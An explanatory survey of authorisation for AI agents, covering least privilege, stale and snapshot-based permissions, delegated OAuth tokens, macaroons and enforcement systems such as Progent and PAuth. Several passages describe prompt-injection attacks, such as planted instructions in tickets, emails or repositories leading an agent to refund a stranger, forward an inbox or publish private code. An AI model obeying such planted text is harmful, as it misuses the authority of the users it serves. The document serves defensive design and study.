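# Least-privilege and snapshot-based authorisation for AI agents

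## What an access decision rests on, and what changes when an agent asks

Authorisation is the step at which a computer system decides whether to allow a request. Before a bank clerk can open a customer's file or a backup program can read a disk, software checks the request against a set of rules. AI agents have made this step harder. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and calls tools to carry out a task, and those tools may send a payment, delete a file or reconfigure a network.

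Two ideas recur in proposals for controlling agents. Least privilege means that an actor holds only the permissions its current task needs. Snapshot-based authorisation means recording the facts a permission was based on, so that a later check can compare them with the facts when the actor acts.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) gives an example that shows why snapshot-based authorisation is useful. An infrastructure agent requests and receives permission to open port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, to the address range 10.0.0.0/16. Before the agent makes the change, the subnet (the block of network addresses concerned) goes out of service.

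The permission now refers to a network that no longer exists, although it was granted correctly and the agent has not misbehaved. The range covers 65,536 addresses, and if someone later assigns them to other machines, a firewall rule meant for the old subnet will let the new machines in.

### The parts of a decision

The terms for analysing such a case long predate AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore "the unit of accountability". A principal may be a person, an organisation or a program. The action is the operation requested, here adding a firewall rule, and the resource is what the operation acts on, here the firewall.

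Authentication verifies who is making a request, while authorisation grants access. People often confuse the two, which is harmful with agents because a genuine agent can request an action it should not take. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress that knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that it may act for this person on this task.

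A policy is the set of rules that maps requests to answers. The decision point evaluates the policy, and the enforcement point allows or blocks the act. Separating them lets one decision point serve many applications, each with its own enforcement point close to what it protects. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardises how an enforcement point sends a request and how a decision point replies, so that neither depends on how the other works internally.

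The OpenID Foundation (2025), the standards body behind the specification, published a draft ten months earlier that shows what a request contains. A request must name a subject (another word for the principal), an action and a resource. It may also include a context, which holds circumstances such as the time of day. In the firewall case, the context would be the most natural place to report that the subnet has gone, unless the decision point looks this up itself. The OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0* leaves this to whoever builds the decision point, and does not cover the decision point's policy language, architecture or management of state. A product could therefore follow the standard and still base its decisions on old information.

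A credential is a key, token or certificate that a system accepts as proof of identity or authority. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary distinguishes two designs that are still in use. An access control list belongs to an object and names the principals who may use it. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that the system accepts as "incontestable proof" that whoever presents it may use the object. Capabilities are convenient because the system does not have to consult a list, but each one reflects a past decision. Unless something checks again, the holder can still use it after the reasons for issuing it no longer apply.

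### Roles and attributes

Access policies differ in the information they use. Under role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to a role such as "network operator", and everyone in the role has them. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines attribute-based access control as evaluating attributes of the subject, the object, the requested operation and, in some cases, the environment against policy.

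For the firewall, a role rule might let network operators edit firewall rules. An attribute rule might let an on-call operator open port 443 to an in-service subnet while an incident is open. Both rules allow the change before the subnet disappears. Afterwards, the role rule still allows it, but the attribute rule refuses it, provided that someone evaluates that rule again with current values.

A richer rule is more exposed to stale data, because every attribute in it is another value that may be out of date when the decision point reads it. A role changes when an administrator edits it, which may be a few times a year, but whether a subnet is in service or a person is on call can change at any minute.

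### Two principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One was least privilege, which calls for every program and every user to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit damage, since an accident or error can only affect what the program could access. Least privilege also leaves fewer programs to check when someone misuses a privilege.

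Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation states that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." Checking takes time, so designers are tempted to save an earlier answer and reuse it. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of such shortcuts because when somebody's authority changes, every saved answer has to be updated. The same problem arises when an agent relies on an hour-old permission to open a port.

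### What an agent does differently

Least privilege is easiest to apply when someone can tell in advance what a program is for. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that phone apps mostly meet this condition. A developer builds an Android app for a fixed set of tasks and declares its permissions, and an analyst can read the code to see whether the app needs them.

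When an agent asks for access, the decision has only a request in ordinary language to rest on. For example, a user might tell a browser agent to comment on a particular GitLab issue (an entry in a software project's list of tasks and faults) that the work is finished. The agent should be able to open that page and write in that comment box, but have no access to anything else in the user's logged-in session. Nobody could have specified these permissions before the user made the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right permissions change again, which is why so much research goes into fitting permissions to the task.

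An agent chooses its actions at run time, and the set of actions available to it can grow. Many agents find tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between models and outside software. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created for that protocol in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. If a company approves an agent to read a calendar and the agent later gains access to a payment tool, it can do considerably more than before, even though its code hasn't changed.

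An agent may also read emails, web pages or support tickets containing instructions that an outsider wrote for it to obey, an attack that engineers call prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a way to bypass authorisation, because an outsider with no authority uses the user's authority through the agent. Telling an agent to ignore all outside instructions would not work, because it needs some of them. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a tool's documentation, which an agent has to follow to use the tool. They also analyse 11 real attacks on agent systems and class one, a theft of data through Microsoft Copilot, as a violation of both least privilege and complete mediation.

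Speed makes all of this worse. An agent can issue many calls in the time a supervisor takes to read one, and it can split a task among sub-agents that run in parallel. Surapani and colleagues describe how information tends to get lost in the hand-overs. The first agent summarises the user's task, the sub-agent receives part of the summary, and the call that reaches the tool carries a credential for the running program but nothing that identifies the user. When sub-agents run in parallel, one can also change a fact on which another's permission depended.

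Despite this, agents usually hold a single broad credential for many tasks. He and Yu describe cloud agents with permissions such as "ec2:*", which covers every operation on Amazon's rented virtual machines. Conventional access management checks whether this identity may perform this operation on this resource. A credential that broad passes the check for almost any operation on those machines, whatever led the agent to attempt it.

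Companies also give their staff broad permissions, but Shajari (2026) points out in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that employees with the technical power to do something foolish are also restrained by professional judgement, supervision, and the prospect of losing a job or a reputation. Much of what makes broad permissions tolerable therefore lies outside the access control system. Some of these restraints have software equivalents, such as a second approval, but the threat of losing a career does not apply to an agent.

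Complete mediation also gets harder, because it is unclear where to put the enforcement point. A browser agent works through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks is nearly meaningless when the same click can close a window or send money. One project that Christodorescu and colleagues discuss instead checks the web requests that the clicks produce, where it is possible to see what the action does.

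Agents also have many ways to make the same change in an outside system. *CONTINUITY* (2026), which presents a prototype for combining security controls on agents, lists second names for the same tool, direct calls to software libraries, browser automation, shell commands, remote agents and recovery procedures. An enforcement point does not protect paths that bypass it. When the prototype's developers disabled mediation on an alternative path, the change went through immediately, even though every cryptographic check on the normal path was still intact.

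### From the decision to its basis

Letting the language model judge its own requests would be a poor solution. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a probabilistic gatekeeper might be right 99% of the time and still be unsafe, because attackers can go looking for the remaining 1%. *Before the Tool Call*, a proposal for checking each act in advance, keeps the model out of the decision altogether. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) defines authorisation as a function:

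authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

Here T is the tool call, with its name, parameters and context. P is the agent's "passport", which holds its identity, capabilities and limits, and Π is the policy. The output D is allow, deny or escalate (pass the decision to someone else, typically a person), and L is a signed log entry. The same inputs always produce the same decision. The function also fails closed, meaning that it denies the call when it cannot complete a required check, such as when the passport has expired or the policy is unavailable.

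Determinism is useful, if only because an auditor can rerun a decision and get the same result. In the firewall case, it helps only if the inputs include the state of the subnet. Otherwise, the function will return "allow" both before and after the subnet disappears. Whether the decision is right therefore depends heavily on which facts go in and when the system read them.

Together, those facts are the authorisation basis. Shajari uses the term for all the current inputs that can affect an agent's authority in general or its permission for one particular act, and notes that a system need not store them as a single object. Identity covers which agent is acting and whose authority it is using. The request is the exact act proposed, including the port, firewall and address range. The policy version identifies which edition of the rules the decision point used. The environment is the condition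 of the systems involved, including whether the subnet is in service. The risk state is the set of current signals, such as an intrusion in progress, that bear on whether an otherwise permitted act should go ahead. Approvals are the consents people have given to the act.

A snapshot records this basis for one decision. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026), a companion paper, describes such a record for a firewall change much like the one above. The record includes the target and port, a digest of evidence such as the current configuration and an incident ticket, the policy version, a human signature and a period of validity. Both papers describe their authors' own system, OpenKedge, so they are better evidence of what a snapshot can contain than of how well snapshots work.

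The facts recorded in a snapshot can later change, even if the agent does not. *CONTINUITY* states, "Admission-time correctness is not finality-time correctness." After a system issues a permit, someone may change the policy, revoke the grant or substitute another caller. Shajari, whose framework has so far been tested only in simulated trading, imagines a trading agent that a firm evaluated under certain assumptions about volatility and liquidity. A severe market disruption then makes those assumptions false. The model, strategy and credentials are unchanged, but the firm no longer has grounds for letting the agent trade alone.

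An "allow" therefore establishes only that the agent was genuine, the request met the policy and the subnet was in service when the decision point read its inputs. Anyone who acts on it an hour later is assuming that all of this is still true. If it is not, they are relying on a stale authorisation, an allow decision used after the facts that justified it have changed. He and Yu propose that the system check the live network again just before the change and refuse to open the port if the subnet has gone.

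## Establishing which agent is acting, and for whom

An authorisation basis starts with identity, and with agents a single name is seldom enough. Suppose a customer asks a brokerage's AI assistant to buy 100 Microsoft shares. The assistant hands the order to another agent that specialises in trades, and the trading system receives a call from that agent. To decide whether to accept the order, the trading system may need to know:

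- which running program sent the call (engineers call a running piece of software a workload)
- how that program is configured, meaning its model, prompt and tools
- which customer it is serving
- which agent, if any, handed it the task

An agent's model, its program and the customer it acts for can each change while the others stay the same. For example, a brokerage can swap its trading agent's model overnight, and the same program can serve one customer now and another a second later.

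### The cost of borrowing the user's login

The quickest way to connect an agent to a service is to let it log in as the user. If an assistant logs in to a trading system this way, the system cannot distinguish the assistant's orders from the customer's own, so it cannot give the assistant a lower spending limit. If the assistant malfunctions, the customer may have to change the password to stop it.

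Microsoft's guidance for companies that deploy agents describes how this kind of confusion stalls an investigation. The logs may show which tool ran, but not who authorised the action, under what role, or whether it was in scope. This is a vendor's advice, not a measured result, but it is hard to dispute because investigators cannot recover from a log a distinction that was missing from the request.

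Many companies make the mistake of giving all their agents one shared credential. Carleton (2026) explains why in *Workload Authorization Grant*, an exploratory draft by an Anthropic engineer that does not represent Anthropic's position. Companies now create agents for individual chat channels, code repositories or pipelines. The person who creates one usually has no authority to issue credentials on the outside services it will use, so everyone reuses the credential that already works. That credential identifies the company to the outside service, but not the agent.

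OAuth, the framework behind the screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar, offers an alternative to both. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes two ways of acting for somebody else: impersonation, where the service sees only the user, and delegation, where it sees that one party is acting for another. Delegation is nearly always the right choice for an agent.

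### One delegated request, step by step

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) describe how to build such a request mostly from existing parts in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Minutes of an online IETF meeting in June (*WIMSE Interim*, 2026) record their reasoning that "AI is software", so its designers are not starting from scratch, and that the designers need to settle identity before reasoning about authorisation.

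In the simpler case, the assistant places the order itself, and it first needs an identity. Kasselman and colleagues require every agent to have exactly one identifier, unique within its organisation's systems. Before issuing a credential for that identifier, a provisioning service inspects the agent. Depending on the risk, it may check the machine the agent runs on, a measurement of its code, or its configuration. If the agent passes, the service issues a short-lived credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. The assistant can then sign messages with its private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature.

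To authorise the assistant, the customer logs in at an authorisation server, the OAuth component that issues tokens, and approves the access the assistant requests. The assistant never handles the customer's password. The server sends the assistant a code, and the assistant authenticates with its own credential to exchange the code for an access token. The token has the customer's identifier in a field called "sub" (for subject) and the assistant's in one called "client_id".

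This token would typically work for many orders. To get a narrower one, the assistant uses token exchange. It sends the broad token back to the server with proof of its own identity, and asks for one that covers a particular service and purpose. The new token still has the customer in "sub", and another field, "act" (for actor), identifies the assistant. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft submitted to the IETF, argues for keeping "client_id" and "act" separate, because the software that registered with the server is not necessarily the party using the authority.

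Finally, the assistant sends the order with the new token and a proof. The proof is a short message, valid only for this request, that the assistant signs with its private key. A thief who copies the token from a log file cannot produce the proof. The assistant could instead prove that it holds the key when it opens an encrypted connection. But Kasselman and colleagues point out that proxies and load balancers often end that connection and start a new one, so the proof never reaches the trading system.

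Inside the brokerage, the order may pass through a dozen smaller services. In *Transaction Tokens*, Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026) propose that the brokerage's gateway exchange the access token for one specific to this order. Their sample token, also for a share purchase, contains the action (buy), the ticker, the quantity of 100, the customer's identifier and the internet address the request came from, and it expires after six minutes. Each service checks the signature, domain and expiry time, then passes the token on unchanged. If a compromised service changed 100 shares to 1,000, the signature would no longer be valid.

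The token does not stop someone from resubmitting the same order before the token expires. A service can remember the transaction numbers it has seen and refuse repeats, but Tulshibagwale and colleagues concede that this may not be feasible when several copies of a service run without shared memory.

The sample token identifies the customer and the workload that requested it, which is the brokerage's gateway, but it does not identify the assistant. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes adding the "act" field and a record of which agent started the chain, which one has the task now and how many hand-overs there have been. At each hand-over between agents, the token service would issue a replacement token with an updated record.

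Kasselman and colleagues also bar the language model from accessing any of these credentials, since an attacker could use prompt injection to make it reveal them. Bu (2026), in an email commenting on the draft, suggests treating the part of the agent that uses credentials as separate from the model that plans. The part that uses credentials can then still enforce a narrower policy, even if the planner is confused.

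At least one deployment has used a similar design. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites a report by Maiti on nine agents that ran in a healthcare company for 90 days, with a separate helper process handling each agent's credentials. Automated security testing still found four high-severity problems.

### The confused deputy

A system can correctly identify everyone involved in a request and still allow somebody's authority to be misused. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the classic case. A compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote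 the billing records.

An agent can easily be led to use its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Suppose a customer-service agent can refund any order, and a stranger writes a support ticket telling it to refund somebody else's order to the stranger's card. The agent requests the refund, and the payment system accepts the request because it comes from a genuine agent with permission to make refunds. If the request had also identified the ticket's author as the person the agent was serving, the payment system could have checked whether that person owned the order.

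Identity records establish whose authority an agent is using, but not whether that person wanted a particular act. If a manager with authority over all refunds had asked the agent to work through the tickets, the token would correctly identify them both, and the stranger's refund would still go through. The transaction token would not stop it either, because it protects the details of an order only after the token service issues the token.

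Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines as an unforgeable ticket. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and the compiler would write with that ticket instead of its own general permission. The user in the story had no ticket for the billing file, so could not have given the compiler one. The refund agent's equivalent would be a permission covering one order, but somebody has to choose the order before the agent reads the stranger's instructions.

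### Narrowing authority at each hand-over

When the assistant passes the share order to the trading agent, it should pass on only the authority that the order needs. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues gave an elegant method in *Macaroons* (2014). A macaroon is a token that any holder can restrict further without contacting the server that issued it. The method uses an HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code that nobody can compute without the key. The server starts with its secret key K, and each restriction adds a link:

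s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, restrictionᵢ)

Say the assistant has a macaroon for trading on the customer's account, with the code s₀. It adds "Microsoft shares only" to get s₁, then "at most 100 shares" to get s₂. It gives the trading agent s₂ and both restrictions, but keeps s₀ and s₁ to itself. The trading agent can add a third restriction by using s₂ as the key. Removing one would require an earlier code, which it cannot compute from s₂. The trading system, which has K, recomputes the chain and checks the order against every restriction.

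Verifying a macaroon requires the secret key, so anyone who can verify one could also create new ones. Macaroons are therefore better suited to an organisation checking its own tokens than to a group of companies that don't trust each other.

Tallam describes a recent token format for agents, by Prakash, that likewise lets holders add restrictions but not remove them, and also records who the agents are. Verification took 0.049 milliseconds, and the prototypes rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's tests. Those results suggest that such tokens are quick to check and hard to forge, but the tests did not measure whether an agent will choose sensible restrictions. If the assistant misreads the order as 1,000 shares, it will pass on a valid token that permits buying 1,000 shares.

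With token exchange, each agent goes back to the server for a narrower token. Every hand-over goes through the server, which can apply its current policy. But the server has to be available each time, and the extra requests may slow down an agent that makes many calls.

Token exchange also provides a weak record of earlier actors. A token can list them in its "act" field, but an early IETF draft on the problem describes these entries as "informational only". The later version, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan et al., 2026), adds that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating the path from one exchange to the next. It proposes six formats, which disclose all of the chain, part of it or only the current actor, in either a declared or a verified form. A company might well prefer to disclose less, since a full chain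 would show outsiders how its internal systems fit together.

### What is standard, draft or product

Most of these mechanisms are unfinished. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and an individual draft has no endorsement until a working group adopts it. The table gives the latest status found for each document as of early October 2026.

| Document | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones and colleagues) | Exchanging one token for another | Proposed Standard, published in January 2020 |
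| *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* | Carrying a user's authority to another organisation's server | Approved; awaiting publication in June 2026 |
| *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale and colleagues) | Following one transaction through a company's services | Working-group draft, version 11, 30 July 2026 |
| *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman and colleagues) | Combining the parts for agents | Version 03 of 6 July 2026, since adopted and replaced by a working-group draft |
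| Proposals by Raut, McGuinness, Prasad and colleagues and Carleton | Representing agents and chains of agents in tokens | Individual drafts, April to August 2026 |

*Transaction Tokens* is the most advanced of the drafts still in a working group. The group has reached consensus on it and plans to send it to the IETF's steering group in December 2026. The chaining document has already passed that stage, according to the IETF's *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026), a draft that mainly reports one working public demonstration of both.

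Kasselman and colleagues intended their document as informational, so it would have been guidance, not a standard, even if the IETF had published it unchanged. The workload identifier, credential and proof formats it relies on were also still drafts in June, according to the document list for the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* group.

In 2025 the OpenID Foundation published a white paper on agent identity, separate from its API for access decisions. Tallam describes the paper as a consensus document. A white paper can help companies agree on the problem, but they can't test a product against it. Tallam also lists OIDC-A, a proposal by Benameur and colleagues to extend the Foundation's login standard, OpenID Connect, to cover agents and the chains of delegation behind them.

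SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is already used to give workloads identifiers and short-lived credentials. Kasselman and colleagues call it "widely deployed and operationally mature" and allow an agent to use a SPIFFE identifier as its own. Several of them work for companies that sell identity services, so they are not neutral judges. SPIFFE's record also comes from identifying software in general, which is good evidence that a company can tell thousands of programs apart but weaker evidence that it can track whom each agent is serving.

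### Authority in a chain of agents

Tallam, of Kamiwaza AI, which builds AI software for businesses, argues that chains of agents cause authorisation failures even when nobody attacks them. In Tallam's main example, an analyst working on an acquisition asks for a summary of liabilities that could change the target company's valuation. An orchestrating agent splits the task into parts covering financial documents, legal annexes and a review committee's memo. A retrieval agent fetches the documents, and a synthesis agent writes the summary.

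The retrieval agent may read the shared deal room but not the committee's restricted workspace, which holds the memo about a possible further liability. If the access control blocks the memo as it should, but the synthesis agent presents its summary as complete, the analyst will conclude that there are no other liabilities and so be badly misinformed.

In Tallam's notation, auth(s, r, t) specifies whether subject s may access resource r at time t, and delegate(s₁, s₂, t) is the set of permissions that s₁ passes to s₂. A workflow is a directed graph whose nodes are agent actions and whose edges are data flows. Conventional access control evaluates auth one node at a time, but Tallam wants a guarantee about the whole graph, which is difficult for three reasons.

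One problem is deciding how much authority each agent should have. Letting every agent inherit all of the analyst's permissions abandons least privilege, but restricting each agent to its own permissions may leave the system unable to finish the job. Tallam requires that authority not grow as it passes down the chain, and that the analyst's permission be necessary but not sufficient for each access. A natural way to satisfy these conditions is to let the retrieval agent open a file only if the analyst may read it, the agent may read it, and the orchestrator passed on that permission.

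Harmless pieces of information can add up to something sensitive. Tallam cites an attack that splits a legitimate request into parts that are each harmless but together break the security policy, with a 71% success rate across 14 business scenarios. There is no general solution, but a system can record which sources went into a result and forbid certain combinations. Tallam also reports that Palumbo and colleagues raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% by tracking how each result depended on earlier ones. Another difficulty is that a permission may lapse while the workflow is still running.

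Tallam derives seven requirements from these problems. Agents must have their own identities and permissions, and the system must record and limit each delegation. It must also check authority at every retrieval, enforce rules about combining data, and keep one self-contained record of the workflow. Its operators must choose deliberately when checks happen and be able to trace every result that came from an improper access. Tallam finds that no existing framework meets all seven, though this is partly because the list is so broad.

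Tallam's own evidence comes from faults on one business AI platform. In the first fault, the software failed to attach a user's session to a particular workspace and silently fell back to a general login, so later requests could reach data outside the workspace. In another, the platform reported that a user had entered a workspace even though the attachment had failed. The engineers fixed both faults by making the platform refuse the request whenever the attachment fails.

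Both failures were faults in a user's login session and could have happened on a platform with no agents. The second also shows that a record of delegation can be false. Together they are better evidence for failing closed than for the claim that long chains of agents fail in a new way.

### When the agent itself changes

An agent may run for months, and in that time its owners may replace its model, rewrite its prompt and give it new tools. Tallam leaves open whether it is still the same principal after such changes, and the answer probably depends on why someone is asking.

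An investigator wants to be able to link an agent's actions over time. If the brokerage's assistant made a suspicious trade in March and another in June, its records should connect the two, even if the model changed in May. To make this possible, Carleton's draft gives each agent a permanent identifier that no other agent ever receives, and treats the agent's name, groups and roles as separate properties that can change. Microsoft likewise advises companies to keep an agent's identity stable and make its extra privileges temporary.

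Someone deciding what the agent may do needs to know which configuration is running. The brokerage may have approved the assistant after testing one model with one prompt, and those tests are weak evidence of how a different model would behave. A policy that checks only the identifier would apply the old approval to the new configuration unnoticed. Microsoft recommends mandatory re-approval when a workflow changes materially, but does not define "materially".

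A third fault on Tallam's platform was that it verified the identity of its extensions but not their configuration. It checked their credentials, but not whether their code came from a trusted build process. Somebody could have built an extension from unverified code and still presented valid credentials. The engineers fixed this by building extensions on verified base images.

The practical answer is to record the identifier and the configuration separately, so that a policy can require both the right agent and an approved version. This could be done during the provisioning checks in Kasselman and colleagues' design, because a program must pass them again when it renews its short-lived credential. However, the design doesn't specify which evidence to collect, and a change made just after a renewal wouldn't be checked until the next one.

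Choosing what counts as the configuration is harder. A sensible middle ground is to include the fixed instructions, the list of tools and the model's version. A cryptographic fingerprint of the program's code alone would stay the same if someone edited a prompt stored elsewhere, while a fingerprint of everything the model reads would change with each message, so any approval would become invalid after the first reply. A brokerage that rents its model from another company usually has only a version name to record, however, and must trust the supplier not to change the model behind it.

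## Limiting permissions to what the task needs

Even a correctly identified agent may hold far more authority than its task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that a user connects to GitHub, where programmers store code in repositories. One common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and lets it use them in every repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository.

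An attacker can use any permissions an agent has beyond those its task needs. In one reported attack, an instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented this. But if the user's next task was to fix a failing build, the agent would have needed a different token, one that let it change code.

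### Five places to set a limit

The bluntest way to limit an agent is to hide tools from it. For the issue summary, the assistant's owner could show it only the two reading tools. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the visible tools as the agent's standing authority and argues for adding a high-risk tool only when the task needs it. However, hiding a tool does not reduce the token's permissions, and the assistant might still use the token through a shell command.

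A tool can also be available at one step of a task and not at another. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. At first, the agent only needs to find that email. The list includes posting a summary of the user's recent emails to their account on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the agent has a reason to use Slack only once it has read the list.

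An agent with permission to post on Slack can still message anyone, so the next limit is on a tool's arguments, the values the agent supplies when it calls the tool. For example, once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, "alice", a rule can require every message to go to alice.

Limits on data matter because a tool can do the right job and still return more data than the task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a user's calendar. A calendar tool can answer it, but so can a tool that searches the user's whole workspace, including unrelated emails and files.

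Finally, an agent can limit the permissions it gives a sub-agent. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) splits an agent in two. A trusted agent plans the task, and an untrusted agent with restricted privileges reads material such as web pages. The trusted agent receives a reference number in place of the untrusted text, so it can pass the text along without reading it. If a news page contains an instruction to delete the user's files, the agent that reads the page should not have a tool that can delete them.

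Kim and colleagues report that none of the attacks succeeded in their tests. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks and attacks, their agent completed 55.67% of tasks while remaining secure, compared with 27.84% for an ordinary agent. Almost half the tasks were still either unfinished or unsafe.

### How Progent enforces its rules

Progent mainly limits steps and arguments. It sits between the agent and its tools and checks every call against a policy, which is a list of rules. Each rule has the form:

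effect tool when {conditions}, fallback

The effect is "allow" or "forbid". The conditions test the call's arguments, for example whether a number is below a limit, a recipient is on a list or a piece of text fits a pattern. The fallback determines what happens if Progent blocks the call. A rule for the Slack example might be:

allow send_slack_msg when {to = "alice"}, return an error message

When the agent calls a tool, Progent checks the call without using a language model. It selects the rules for that tool, puts the "forbid" rules first, and follows the first rule whose conditions hold. If there is no such rule, it blocks the call.

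A fallback can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message to the agent. The default message gives the reason for the refusal, repeats the user's original task and suggests trying other tools or arguments, which helps the agent continue the task. For example, if one of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com and the agent tries to obey, Progent blocks the forwarding, but the agent can still post the summary.

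### How a model writes and updates the rules

Progent has a language model write each policy because the right permissions depend on the request. The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads any outside content. For the to-do list, this policy allows only a search for an email with the right sender and subject.

After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy may need to change. At this stage, it sees the request and the call, but not the result, which might contain an attacker's text. If it decides the policy needs changing, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.

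Progent then compares the two policies. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. The new policy P′ is a narrowing if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy update is a narrowing if the old policy already allowed every call that the new policy allows. If the new policy allows even one extra call, the update is an expansion. Progent checks this with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be satisfied. Progent applies narrowings automatically, but an expansion needs approval.

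In the example, adding the email and Slack tools after the agent reads the to-do list expands the set of permitted calls, and restricting Slack messages to alice narrows it. Between approvals, the set can only shrink. If the planted instruction persuades the model to add the tool for sending email, whoever has to approve that expansion can refuse it.

An organisation can add its own fixed rules, which Progent applies before the task's policy. If a fixed rule forbids a call, nothing the model writes can allow it.

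### What Progent achieved in tests

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, which simulates banking, Slack, travel and office work, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent. With other models as the agent, task completion stayed about the same or fell slightly.

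Most of this improvement came from the first policy. When Shi and colleagues switched off updates, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2.5% of the time. This makes sense because many AgentDojo requests specify the agent's task from the start. Updates matter much more for tasks like the to-do list, where the agent discovers its instructions along the way.

The 1.0% figure shows that the model wrote narrow policies and that planted text seldom led it to widen them. It is not evidence for the solver, because Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in that test, to represent a careless user, so the solver's verdict could not have stopped anything. Attacks aimed at the updates, such as planted instructions to allow all tools, raised the success rate only slightly.

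Attacks succeeded less often when Progent denied every expansion, and none succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion. Shi and colleagues assumed that this reviewer had strong security awareness and would reject any expansion that added a malicious address, so the second result applies to reviewers who can recognise the attacker.

The tests provide less evidence about limiting what an agent reads. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task. This is a sensible way to avoid blocking useful work, but it exempted those tools from least privilege.

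### Rules from administrators and rules from the request

One advantage of an administrator's rule is that somebody can review it before any agent runs. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), people specify and review in advance the actions and resources allowed for each test task, and the model cannot add to them. This would work for a company whose agents repeat a few known tasks, but not for an assistant that might receive any request.

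General rules written in advance tend to permit more than the task needs. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a $500 cap on each payment, which would let an agent pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. An ordinary OAuth permission to make transfers is looser still, because it covers any amount to any recipient. Sharma and colleagues argue that narrower permissions cannot fully solve this, because the right amount may depend on a number that nobody knows until the task is under way.

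The PAuth system derives its rules from the user's request. Suppose a user writes, "if the balance of my Citi credit card is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account". The user signs this text so that the agent cannot alter it, and both banks receive a copy. A language model at Chase translates the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary software then extracts the one call that Chase should expect, without running the program. That call is a transfer to Citi of a quarter of the balance, if the balance is over $1,000.

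Chase also needs to know the balance and can't trust the agent to report it. When the agent asks Citi, Citi returns a signed record stating that the balance is $1,200 and that this number came from a balance query on the user's account. The agent passes the record to Chase with its request. Chase verifies Citi's signature, checks that $1,200 is more than $1,000 and divides the balance by four. It accepts a transfer of $300 to Citi, but if the agent asks for $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user.

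Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 legitimate tasks and 634 altered calls, which changed a value, used a different tool or skipped a condition. PAuth accepted every task and stopped every altered call to ask the user. Operator-level permissions like OAuth's let through every call that kept the right tool but changed its arguments. Forty-four of the tasks needed at least three calls, so approving each call by hand would have been tedious.

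These results are excellent, but Sharma and colleagues built the benchmark themselves and assumed that every request was unambiguous, that the user reviewed each one carefully, and that each server had a model that could translate it correctly. Every server involved also sees the text of the request, so a user who mentions a medical reason for a payment would disclose it to the bank.

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's tool interface before deployment and then limits which tools the agent can use at each step of its task. It treats too little access as a problem as well as too much. This approach requires less from outside services than PAuth does, but limiting tools does not by itself allow a $300 transfer while blocking a $301 one.

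Tests by Shi and colleagues suggest that this distinction matters. They compared Progent with an older defence in which a model picks the tools for a task in advance and removes the rest. The older defence let more attacks through and blocked more legitimate work, because it could only allow or remove a whole tool.

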